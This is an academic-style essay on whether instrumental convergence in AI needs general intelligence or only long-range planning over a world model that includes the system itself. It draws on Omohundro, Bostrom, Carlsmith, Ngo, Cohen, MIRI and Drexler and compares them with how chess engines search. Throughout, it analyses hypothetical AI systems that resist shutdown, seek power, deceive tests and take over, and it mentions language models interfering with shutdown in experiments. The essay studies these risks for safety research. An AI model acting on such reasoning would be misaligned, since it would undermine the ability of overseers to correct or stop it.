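# Does instrumental convergence require general intelligence, or only long-range planning over a rich world model?

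## What instrumental convergence claims and what the question asks

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. An agent seeks its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve something else. Staying in operation is the usual example of an instrumental goal that very different agents would share, since a system that has stopped running can do nothing more to achieve its goals.

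The claim matters in debates about AI safety because it seems to let people make predictions about a system without knowing its final goals. It is less clear whether the claim holds only for systems with general intelligence, or for any system that plans far ahead with a good enough model of its surroundings. The most familiar example, a robot that plays chess, does not show which is true.

### Omohundro's chess robot

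The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented the robot at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He said that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

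The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later version, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The chess robot has a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that rises when it wins games against good players. It picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't win games, so that outcome scores very low and the robot adopts the subgoal of preventing it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because the utility function doesn't penalize murder. It also has reasons to rob banks and break into computers, because money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power would run its algorithms. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to care about checkers as well, since it would then play less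 chess.

Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal, meaning one that concerns a single activity, in this case winning at chess. But it is not a narrow system, meaning one that is competent in a single domain, whatever its goal. To get from chess to bank robbery, the robot has to know what a plug does and who is reaching for it, that money buys tuition, where the money is, and how to break into someone else's computer. We can therefore learn little from the example about ordinary chess programs, which search only over positions on a board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) says that the example cannot, by definition, be extended to them.

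Other thought experiments also give a broadly capable agent a narrow goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses an example from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, in which a superintelligent Go player considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. The player also works out that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off.

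### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and its standard wording. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, some instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". This holds, in Bostrom's phrase, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom names five:

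- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can still act on its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of one's final goals from change. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them then.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
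- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

Tarsney observes that many, if not all, such goals fit under the heading of power. Power-seeking, in this sense, means acting to gain or keep the ability to reach many possible goals, whether by avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or influencing people. Omohundro's and Bostrom's early papers make little explicit use of the word "power", but Alexander Turner and colleagues later defined it mathematically.

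Instrumental convergence is claimed for a wide range of goals and situations, but not for all of them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro grants that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a more ordinary exception. A system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarded resources or a better mind, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Bostrom notes that the situation matters too, since an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent without cheap technology may find extra resources not worth acquiring.

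But a modest goal may not stop an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

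### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's sentence contains an inference that several philosophers have broken into its parts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of Thorstad's own goals. But Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

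Gallow draws the same distinction. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with all sorts of ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow also points out that "the system will be incentivised to do it" can mean either that the outcome would be valuable to the system or that pursuing it would be a sensible choice. Showing the first doesn't show the second, let alone that the system will pursue the outcome.

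A system can seek power and fail to get it. Tarsney treats success as part of an additional premise, that a superhuman agent which values power would be dangerous, perhaps because it would get the power. People need this premise to argue from power-seeking to catastrophe. The prospect of success also affects whether an attempt makes sense. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI's attempt at takeover as rational only if it has some realistic chance of working from the AI's own perspective. Small acts of power-seeking, such as copying a file or ignoring a stop command, require much less.

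Whether instrumental convergence requires general intelligence depends on when instrumental goals are useful to a system and when the system would pursue them. How much intelligence an AI would need to defeat human opposition is a separate question. It could well need a great deal, even if quite limited systems have reasons to try.

### What the word "intelligent" covers

Something can be useful to a system that has almost no abilities. Electricity helps any chess program win games, whether or not the program represents electricity. But whether a system pursues what is useful to it does depend on its abilities. Bostrom connects usefulness to pursuit through intelligence, arguing that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has.

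Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it requires breadth. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", but allows that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational about means in every domain. Häggström quotes two other definitions. Legg and Hutter's measures the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", which makes breadth part of intelligence. Stuart Russell's depends only on whether what an entity does is likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. A system that pilots drones superbly but can do nothing else would rate highly under Russell's definition and poorly under Legg and Hutter's.

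At least four abilities are in play here, and they can come apart.

Breadth, or generality, is the range of domains in which a system can predict and act competently, and it comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as one of several dimensions of an AI agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their five levels as a correction to an earlier scheme with only two, narrow and general. At the top is a system that can do every human cognitive task. Well below it is a system mentioned in *The shutdown problem* that holds conversations, plays Atari video games and stacks blocks with a robot arm. This system has real breadth, but none of those tasks requires a plan that outlasts the session.

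Skill within a domain is how well a system performs in it. *The shutdown problem* also cites an AI that beats human champions at drone racing. Such a system must handle the course and its own flight extremely well, but it needs no information about who owns the drone.

The planning horizon is how far into the future consequences count when a system chooses an action. A program that schedules water releases from a reservoir might look years ahead while representing only rainfall, demand and the water level.

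Suppose that the chess robot wins one game a day, and that its owner will switch it off for good after ten more games. The robot could instead spend today disabling the switch, giving up today's win, and then play on forever. A common way to model the planning horizon is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a win for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.5, all the wins from the eleventh day onwards are together worth about 0.002 of a win today, so disabling the switch isn't worthwhile. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth about 90 wins. Continued operation would help the robot's goal in both cases, but only the far-sighted robot has a reason to give up today's win for it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the underlying point as a matter of logic: if a goal requires a system to keep operating for some period, then shutdown before that period ends reduces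 how far the system attains the goal.

The fourth ability is a world model of sufficient scope. A world model is whatever a system represents, explicitly or not, about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and its scope is the set of things it includes. The things that matter for instrumental convergence are the system itself, its off switch, its operators and the resources outside its task. A model can be extremely detailed without including any of these, or include all of them and little else. For example, a program that plans maintenance for the data centre it runs in would have to represent the servers, including its own, the technicians who switch them off and the spare capacity elsewhere in the building. It might still be unable to play draughts or write a letter.

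ChatGPT-3.5, one of the systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, is closer to the opposite case. As a stand-alone chatbot, it could discuss off switches, electricity bills and company hierarchies, but it stopped after answering each message. Tarsney writes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers can build them into larger systems that plan how to achieve a user's objective, carry out the plan and revise it as results come in.

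That last step also changes the action set, meaning the actions that are available to a system and that it considers. A chatbot can describe an investment strategy, but an agent with the right tools can place the trades. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes the available actions from autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured the system, and from planning over long periods, which depends on its memory and the underlying model. An action must also be one the system considers. If a robot has an internet connection but its planner lists only legal chess moves, it will never consider sending an email.

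### Two answers and the evidence that would separate them

One possible answer is that instrumental convergence requires competence across many domains, which would exclude a specialised system however far ahead it plans. The other is that long-range planning is enough, provided that the world model includes the system, its operators and the resources around it, and that the system has some way to affect them. The claim would then apply to the data-centre program.

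A proof could support the planning answer by deriving the incentive from assumptions about the planning horizon and the available actions, without assuming anything about how many domains the system has mastered. Such a proof would show which choice is best for a given goal, but we would need experiments to learn whether real systems make that choice. The cleanest experiment would take a narrow system, add its off switch to its world model, lengthen its planning horizon, and test whether it starts to protect the switch.

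The breadth answer would be stronger if narrow systems kept ignoring the switch under those conditions, and if the behaviour appeared once researchers broadened the systems' competence while holding the planning horizon fixed. An argument that a system can't have a rich world model without broad competence would also support it. Perhaps a model good enough to cover operators, money and outside computers already amounts to competence in many domains. In that case the data-centre program is far more general than it looks, and the two answers largely merge.

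Much striking behaviour would not help decide between the two answers. Agents built on language models tend to have both broad abilities and a wide-ranging world model, so an agent that resists shutdown shows at most that the combination is enough. If trainers reward a system directly for surviving, survival may be part of its goal rather than a means to something else. Trial-and-error learning could also give a system a habit of avoiding its off switch even if it never plans. Omohundro extends the drives to anything trying to accomplish something, including insect hives and bacteria. If he is right, instrumental convergence requires less than either answer claims.

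## Which abilities the informal arguments require

Omohundro extends the argument for instrumental convergence to bacteria, but few other writers on AI risk do. Those who argue that AI systems might seek power usually have a particular kind of system in mind, and several of them list its abilities. The lists differ partly because some authors mainly want to explain why a system would seek power, and others want to explain how it could succeed.

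### Strategic awareness without all-round superiority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the list that others cite most often. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assesses an argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems in the argument have three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
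- Agentic planning. The system makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness. The models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith requires superiority only in some set of tasks that confer power, not in all domains, and says explicitly that this condition is weaker than "human-level AI", superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several smaller systems working together can also meet it.

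Carlsmith includes advanced capability because he wants to discuss systems whose power-seeking could plausibly disempower everyone. Agentic planning and strategic awareness describe the kind of thinking that makes the usefulness of power relevant to what a system does. Only these two properties matter for whether a system has an incentive to seek power and can act on it, and a system could have both without outperforming people at anything.

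Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an agentic planner, along with MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought in 2021 that self-driving cars lacked it too, since they combined route planning on a fairly limited map of the world with short-term predictions about traffic. A language model might contain a lot of information about power and still lack strategic awareness, which requires using that information to make plans.

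By Carlsmith's rough test, a strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could. The test mainly concerns how much the world model covers, since the system has to reason about itself, its operators and outside resources. But "about as well as a human" is a high standard, and small acts of power-seeking may need only a much cruder model.

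Carlsmith also considers systems that have strategic awareness but only specialised skills. He thinks a system that was excellent at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than an all-rounder and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised systems could still be very dangerous. One that was good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that was good at biology could design a new virus. Breadth of skill therefore affects how much a power-seeking system can do, but Carlsmith doesn't treat it as what gives the system a reason to seek power.

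A system with all three properties might still not seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but plans only for the benefit of one. It might be able to see that more computing power would help, but never consider plans to get it, perhaps because its training discouraged them. Carlsmith suspects that this would be hard to arrange, because the planner would have to keep overlooking something obvious from its own world model.

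### Options, motives and time

Carlsmith decided that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague, and he returned to it in a 2025 essay. The essay is about superintelligent agents, but it doesn't mention breadth of ability in its list of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue". By this it means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

Some of the prerequisites concern agency. The AI must be able to search over plans and choose between them, and its behaviour must result from that process. A language model that writes a decent business plan may not meet this requirement, because it doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and its search must include at least one plan that involves going rogue.

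The motivational prerequisites for going rogue are that the AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and does so over a long enough period to get power and then use it. Going rogue also has to make sense overall, given the alternatives.

Carlsmith explains this last condition with the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run afterwards. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

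Greater capability can give an AI a stronger reason to try to gain power, even if its goals stay the same. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to power, it can pick one that doesn't conflict with any inhibitions it has. But the relevant capability is skill at the particular attempt. A hacking specialist facing a badly protected server may have better odds than a brilliant generalist facing a well-protected one.

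The time requirement bears most directly on the planning answer. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into a lot of extra computing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it. The dangerous agents he has in mind optimise for outcomes over a reasonably long period, "let's say, more than a month".

The planning horizon a system needs depends on how fast it can get power and use it, so no single minimum applies to every system. The 2021 report gives two reasons why long-term objectives favour power-seeking. They leave more time to gain and use power, and they can make a temporary sacrifice worthwhile, such as behaving well until deployment. But the report adds that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. Greater skill can partly make up for a shorter horizon, and vice versa. If the coding agent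 could get its extra computing power in thirty seconds, for example, the ten-minute deadline would no longer rule the plan out.

A short horizon also limits how much power is worth having. Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that survival helps this robot only until it has fetched the coffee. It might have a reason to avoid being switched off before then, but it has little reason to secure its power supply for the next decade.

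### Why long-term planners make a category of their own

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* whose authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposes regulating AI systems by their planning horizon and singles out "long-term planning agents". The host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read out the definition in an interview with Michael Cohen, the lead author. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better advance a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition doesn't mention how many domains the algorithm has mastered.

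Cohen and colleagues start with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it reward. If an advanced system aims to maximise its reward, plans far enough ahead, and people sometimes withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to stop those people from controlling its reward whenever it gets the opportunity. They then extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, which they say have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

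In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen says that some possible agents of this kind would be extremely good for us. He treats them as a class because nobody knows how to make them safe. Testing doesn't solve this, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

Cohen and colleagues do include skill in their proposal, which would forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. They are concerned about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. The reservoir program seems to fit the definition of a long-term planning agent, but it would hardly be capable enough to be banned.

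Cohen has also designed an agent whose horizon is limited independently of its other abilities. He describes this "boxed myopic" design in the Center for AI Policy interview. A reinforcement learner sits in a sealed room, talks to a person, and tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. An intelligent enough agent would understand how its actions affect the whole universe, but it would have no reason to influence the outside world because nothing outside the room can change its reward for the current episode.

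If the design works as Cohen describes, broad intelligence and a complete world model are not enough to produce the usual incentives. The agent might still try to control things inside the room, including the person, but it would seek power only within the scope of its goals.

Cohen's own argument for catastrophe does assume something close to breadth. In the interview, he assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about what is going on in the world at least as well as people can, and that some available course of action would lead to a successful takeover. These assumptions support the very strong conclusion that the agent would probably seize control of human infrastructure and cause human extinction as a side effect. A system would need much less understanding to notice that one particular operator keeps withholding its reward.

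### How goals become large in scale

Engineers can sometimes set a system's planning horizon directly. They usually can't choose the goals of a learning system as precisely, and it's less obvious why one trained on short tasks would develop goals about the distant future.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at OpenAI, has argued that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power. Ngo describes goal-directed agency in terms of six traits:

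| Trait | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future |
| Coherence | Works as a unit towards the plan it judges best |
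| Flexibility | Adapts its plan when circumstances change |

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a system that learned only from abstract data might develop a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the system itself. Breadth is not one of the six traits. Ngo is writing about AGI and expects more intelligent systems to pick up the traits more easily, but doesn't think intelligence brings them automatically. The human visual system, for example, does sophisticated work without being particularly goal-directed.

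Scale is the trait that needs the most explaining, because developers always train agents in environments much smaller than the world. Ngo and colleagues address this with the concept of "broadly-scoped goals", which they define as goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. This definition groups long horizons with breadth, although a goal can have a long horizon without being broad, such as keeping one reservoir full for fifty years.

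Ngo and colleagues expect long-range goals to arise mostly through generalisation, when a system applies what it has learned to situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. It seems to have learned a form of obedience that didn't depend on the language. A more advanced system might extend a goal to longer periods in the same way. Ngo and colleagues add that a goal may be simpler to represent without a time limit, so training may favour goals that have none. Developers might also produce long-range goals more directly, by training systems on long tasks such as scientific research or running an organisation.

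Breadth matters in this account because a system with very general concepts is more likely to extend its goals beyond what its developers intended. Ngo and colleagues also assume breadth from the start, defining AGI as AI that applies domain-general skills at or above human level to a wide range of tasks. But they are explaining how a learned system might acquire a long horizon by accident. A reservoir program doesn't need general concepts to have a fifty-year horizon if an engineer writes that horizon into it.

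Their account separately requires that the world model support what they call situational awareness. A system has a high degree of situational awareness if it can use knowledge such as how its supervisors will react to its behaviour, and that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware. A system would need to represent these things before it could plan around its own shutdown or retraining.

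### The case for putting generality first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, begins its argument in *The Problem* (2024) with AI companies' aim of building AI general enough to do anything a human can. MIRI argues that systems with human-level generality would probably soon lead to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

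MIRI's reasons are mostly about the limits of human brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, computers can have far larger memories, and developers can redesign software much faster than evolution redesigns a brain. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and within three days was stronger than any human player.

MIRI argues that general AI would quickly become overwhelmingly powerful, and separately claims that superintelligence would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way. Someone could accept both claims and still think that a narrow planner would try to prevent its own shutdown.

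Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives generality a more direct role. He describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, and he pictures a dangerous AI as an agent that pursues consequences into whatever domain they lead. An agent that can predict consequences in many domains can combine means from them, for instance by persuading someone to give it money and then spending the money on computers, while an agent limited to one domain can use only the means it finds there. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimising anything hard enough may by default produce something that chooses actions by their consequences. For example, natural selection doesn't plan, but it eventually produced humans, who do.

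Yudkowsky's picture gives good reason to think that a more general system will find more instrumental goals. A data-centre program that models only servers and maintenance schedules could discover that it benefits from staying switched on, but not that it would benefit from investing in shares or inventing a better chip. So a general system would be more likely to pursue every goal on Bostrom's list, while a specialised one might pursue only self-preservation and one or two resources.

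It's less clear that an agent needs generality to have any instrumental goal at all. Yudkowsky also describes "big-picture strategic awareness", which Carlsmith calls closely related to his own idea. This concerns what the agent knows about its situation, and an agent with only a few skills could have at least a modest version of it.

### Broad capability without a broad agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people could have the benefits of very broad AI without building a general agent. He called his proposal comprehensive AI services. To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another suggest molecules and a third design experiments. Each would get a bounded task, with limited time and resources, and finish when it had delivered the result. Other services would help develop new ones, so the collection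 could eventually do any task a general agent could.

Drexler describes a collection of AI services that together have broad capabilities, though no single service has to pursue a long-range goal. If he is right, an economy could have extremely broad AI capabilities and very little instrumental convergence. This is hard to reconcile with the view that breadth alone produces it.

The usual reply is that people will want agents anyway. Carlsmith accepts part of Drexler's case, saying that translating languages or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and that specialised systems have advantages. But running a company, conducting a series of experiments or winning an election seems to require long plans based on a good understanding of the world. People could stay involved and check each step, but they would slow the system down, and competition would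 give companies a reason to remove them. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says that we would rather get to our destination without driving than get good advice about the route.

Carlsmith also has reservations about this reply, because people have a poor record of predicting that AI would need some ability just because humans use it for the same task. In the 2025 essay, he says that AI companies are trying to build systems that can complete a week-long coding project or run a company, but that many useful tasks take a fairly short time. He doesn't see a strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited horizons.

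The reply from economic pressure is a prediction that, for commercial reasons, the same companies will tend to build both broad systems and long-range planners. It doesn't show that breadth leads to power-seeking.

A more basic difficulty for Drexler is that systems with bounded tasks can combine into a system with an unbounded one. Carlsmith describes a set of systems that together do the strategic planning of a chief executive. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on the company's long-term earnings, another predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they try to maximise long-term earnings within the law, although no single component does. Whether the combined system would have a reason to protect itself depends partly on whether the earnings forecast covers what happens if someone switches the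 planning system off. The relevant horizon is that of the combined system, even if every component finishes its work in a second.

### Power-seeking from learned heuristics

All these arguments rely on planning of some kind. A common objection is that advanced AI may not plan. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions have tended to bring reward in which situations, without learning an explicit model of what its actions cause. The reward adjusts the system's behaviour during training, but it doesn't have to become the system's goal. The system might end up with competing rules of thumb, each active in certain contexts, and no overall goal that power would help it achieve.

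Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that model-free training doesn't rule out planning, because a neural network can learn to plan internally. They expect AGI to plan in any case, since planning is such a flexible way to solve problems. They also argue that a system without any planning could still seek power. Training keeps useful heuristics, and if gaining power is useful for most goals, some of those heuristics may be for gaining power. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that learned heuristics might explain this in some cases.

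A more modest example is a squirrel that buries nuts, gathering resources months before it needs them. Carlsmith mentions it as a case where arguments about the need for planning may mislead us. Evolution has favoured squirrels that bury nuts, whether or not they think about the winter.

If heuristics are enough, a system may need neither general intelligence nor long-range planning. But the squirrel example still depends on a long horizon, because burying nuts spread due to its benefits months later. If only the next hour had affected a squirrel's reproductive success, natural selection would have favoured eating the nuts straight away.

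The same applies to training. With the discount factors used for the chess robot, trial and error would tend to reinforce disabling the off switch at 0.99 and discourage it at 0.5, even if the robot never planned. The horizon would come from how reward is discounted during training. So the heuristics argument weakens the claim that a system must plan explicitly much more than it weakens the claim that horizon matters.

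Heuristics also require experience of similar situations, which planning can do without. A planner with a good model could work out what an off switch does the first time it encountered one, while a system that relies on heuristics must have encountered switches, or something similar enough, in training. Carlsmith sketches a version of instrumental convergence that avoids talk of agents and plans and depends on this kind of experience. If a system reliably brings about a certain result in a wide range of complex circumstances, and power would help bring it about in a new one, we might expect the system to seek power there too. Carlsmith finds this plausible for systems whose training covered enough different circumstances, but less so if the training also selected against visible power-seeking. Broad training may therefore partly substitute for a planner's world model in a system that doesn't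 plan.

Heuristics can also outlast their usefulness. Carlsmith relays an account of an experiment in which Ackley and Littman evolved simple agents in a simulated world where trees offered protection from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. An AI might similarly resist shutdown out of habit when resisting served none of its goals. The resistance would still be a problem for an operator, but it would be weak evidence that the AI was treating survival as a means to something else.

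Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems driven by heuristics may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than coherent planners, and say that researchers still need to test this in complex environments. They think systems with closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, may also be less drawn to it than systems with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure. Their argument is about AGI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, so they don't claim that a narrow system would learn the same heuristics. But the mechanism they describe, in which training preserves whatever has proved useful, doesn't require such broad ability.

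### The requirements side by side

Several authors require breadth or great skill mainly because they want to explain how AI could defeat human opposition. In the table, "assumed" means that the kind of AI under discussion has the ability, whether or not the incentive to seek power depends on it. Drexler's row describes a single service, which he proposes as an alternative to a power-seeking agent.

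| Author | Breadth | Horizon | Scope of the world model | Skill level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Not required; some set of power-conferring tasks is enough | Not part of the definition, but long-term objectives strengthen the incentive | The effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world | Above the best humans at those tasks, so that power-seeking would be a serious threat |
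| Carlsmith, 2025 | Not among the prerequisites, though the essay is about superintelligence | Long enough to gain power and use it; more than a month by default | Enough to recognise routes to power and their benefits | Enough to make the attempt worthwhile overall |
| Ngo | Assumed, but not one of the six traits | Long, as part of "scale" | Includes the system and its effects on the world | Greater intelligence makes the traits easier to acquire |
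| Ngo and colleagues | Assumed, and helps to explain how goals become large in scale | Long | The system, its training and its supervisors | At or above human level on a wide range of tasks |
| Cohen and colleagues | Not part of the definition of a long-term planning agent | Long, by definition | Enough to see how people stand in the way of the goal | Far better than humans at long-term planning, for the agents of most concern |
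| MIRI | Central | Goal-oriented behaviour expected of superintelligence | As good as or better than a human's | Above humans in all capacities |
| Drexler | Low; breadth comes from many services together | Short, because each task is bounded | What the task needs | High within the task |
| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Assumed | Open-ended goals favour extreme power-seeking | Learned heuristics may take the place of an explicit model | Above humans in virtually all capacities |

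## Whether a planner can have reasons to act outside its task

AlphaGo plans extremely well, but Carlsmith denies that it has strategic awareness, because its model covers only a Go board. Some critics go further, arguing from such programs that a search algorithm's goal means nothing outside the space it searches. If so, a chess program can't have a reason to resist shutdown, however strong it becomes.

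### The search-space objection

Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected to Omohundro's chess robot example in its essay on the basic AI drives. It argued that programmers decide which positions and moves a chess program searches through, and they write the search procedure. On this view, only the programmers have goals of their own. Even if we say for convenience that the program's goal is to win, "winning" means only reaching certain positions on a board. More computing power would let the program examine more of those positions, but it wouldn't lead the program to steal money, because theft isn't a chess move and nothing in the program connects theft with the score.

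*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar objection to programs that learn. "Trying to win" explains a trained program's choices among legal moves very well. But many goals would produce the same moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world. The program doesn't seek out more games or bait weak human opponents into mistakes. Its training rewards only good moves, so any part of its network that modelled the wider world would waste computing power.

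Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would protect itself includes the premise that "being turned off means that you play no chess". This is true of every chess program, but it is a fact about computers, and a planner can use it to choose an action only if its model includes that fact.

### How chess engines search

AlphaZero, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, plays chess with great skill without such facts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain how it chooses a move in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network receives a stack of 8-by-8 grids that record where the pieces are now and where they were in the previous seven positions. The grids also record details such as the number of moves so far and whether each side may still castle. The network returns a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves and an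 estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero then simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and the rules of chess determine which position follows. The network's estimates of the positions reached affect which moves later simulations explore. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its simulations tried most often.

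Stockfish, which lost 28 of its 100 games against AlphaZero and drew the rest, searches differently. It works through moves and replies, assuming each side will choose its best option, and skips branches that can't affect the decision. It examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, but all of them were chess positions. Although Stockfish's developers have since replaced its hand-written scoring rules with a neural network, it still searches over the same legal moves.

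Neither program's search includes a branch in which someone unplugs it. AlphaZero's training used more than 5,000 specialised chips, but its input cannot represent any of them. Its horizon also stops at the end of the game. The network estimates only the result of the game in progress, so whether AlphaZero will be running tomorrow does not affect that estimate.

The commands that stop a chess engine come from outside its search. python-chess' *UCI engine communication*, a guide to software for controlling chess engines, describes a "stop" command that ends the calculation and a "quit" command that closes the engine. In Stockfish, either command sets a flag that halts the search. So the program responds to shutdown commands, but its search compares moves without including shutdown as a possible event.

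*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, another online post, imagines giving a Go program 1,000 times more data, computing power and network size. The program would play much better but still couldn't represent being turned off. The post also argues that no existing AI resists shutdown, not even the automated trading systems that make economically significant decisions. The claim about Go programs still holds, but this broader claim is out of date because researchers have since seen language models interfere with shutdown in experiments.

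### Where the limit lies

Chess and Go engines show that great skill at a task isn't enough to make a system resist shutdown, but not what would happen if the same goal guided a planner with a wider model of the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems calls this reply "begging the question", since an algorithm will obviously find tactics outside chess if its designers have given it actions outside chess. In its example, no one should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants is taught to play chess and kills its opponent.

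The reply does beg the question if it is meant to defend the claim that ordinary chess programs are dangerous. But the drone example also implies that a planner with the goal of winning at chess can have reasons to act outside the game. The drone and the chess program could share that goal and be equally good at chess, but they differ in what they can represent and do.

The goal needs only a small extension to cover futures in which the machine is off. If the goal is to win as many games as possible, such a future adds no wins, and an engineer could write this into a planner's score directly. *Chess bots do not have goals* has a stronger case against learned systems, because training on legal moves doesn't determine how a system would evaluate anything else. We can't assume that a program trained to win on the board would still try to win if someone connected it to the outside world.

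Lack of breadth isn't the obstacle either. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A program that merged the three and added a hundred more board games would be far broader, but it still wouldn't represent its off switch. Now suppose a programmer added one command to the chess version alone, which disables the switch, and extended the model and the score to cover what the command does. That program could plan to stay on, even though it would be barely broader than the original.

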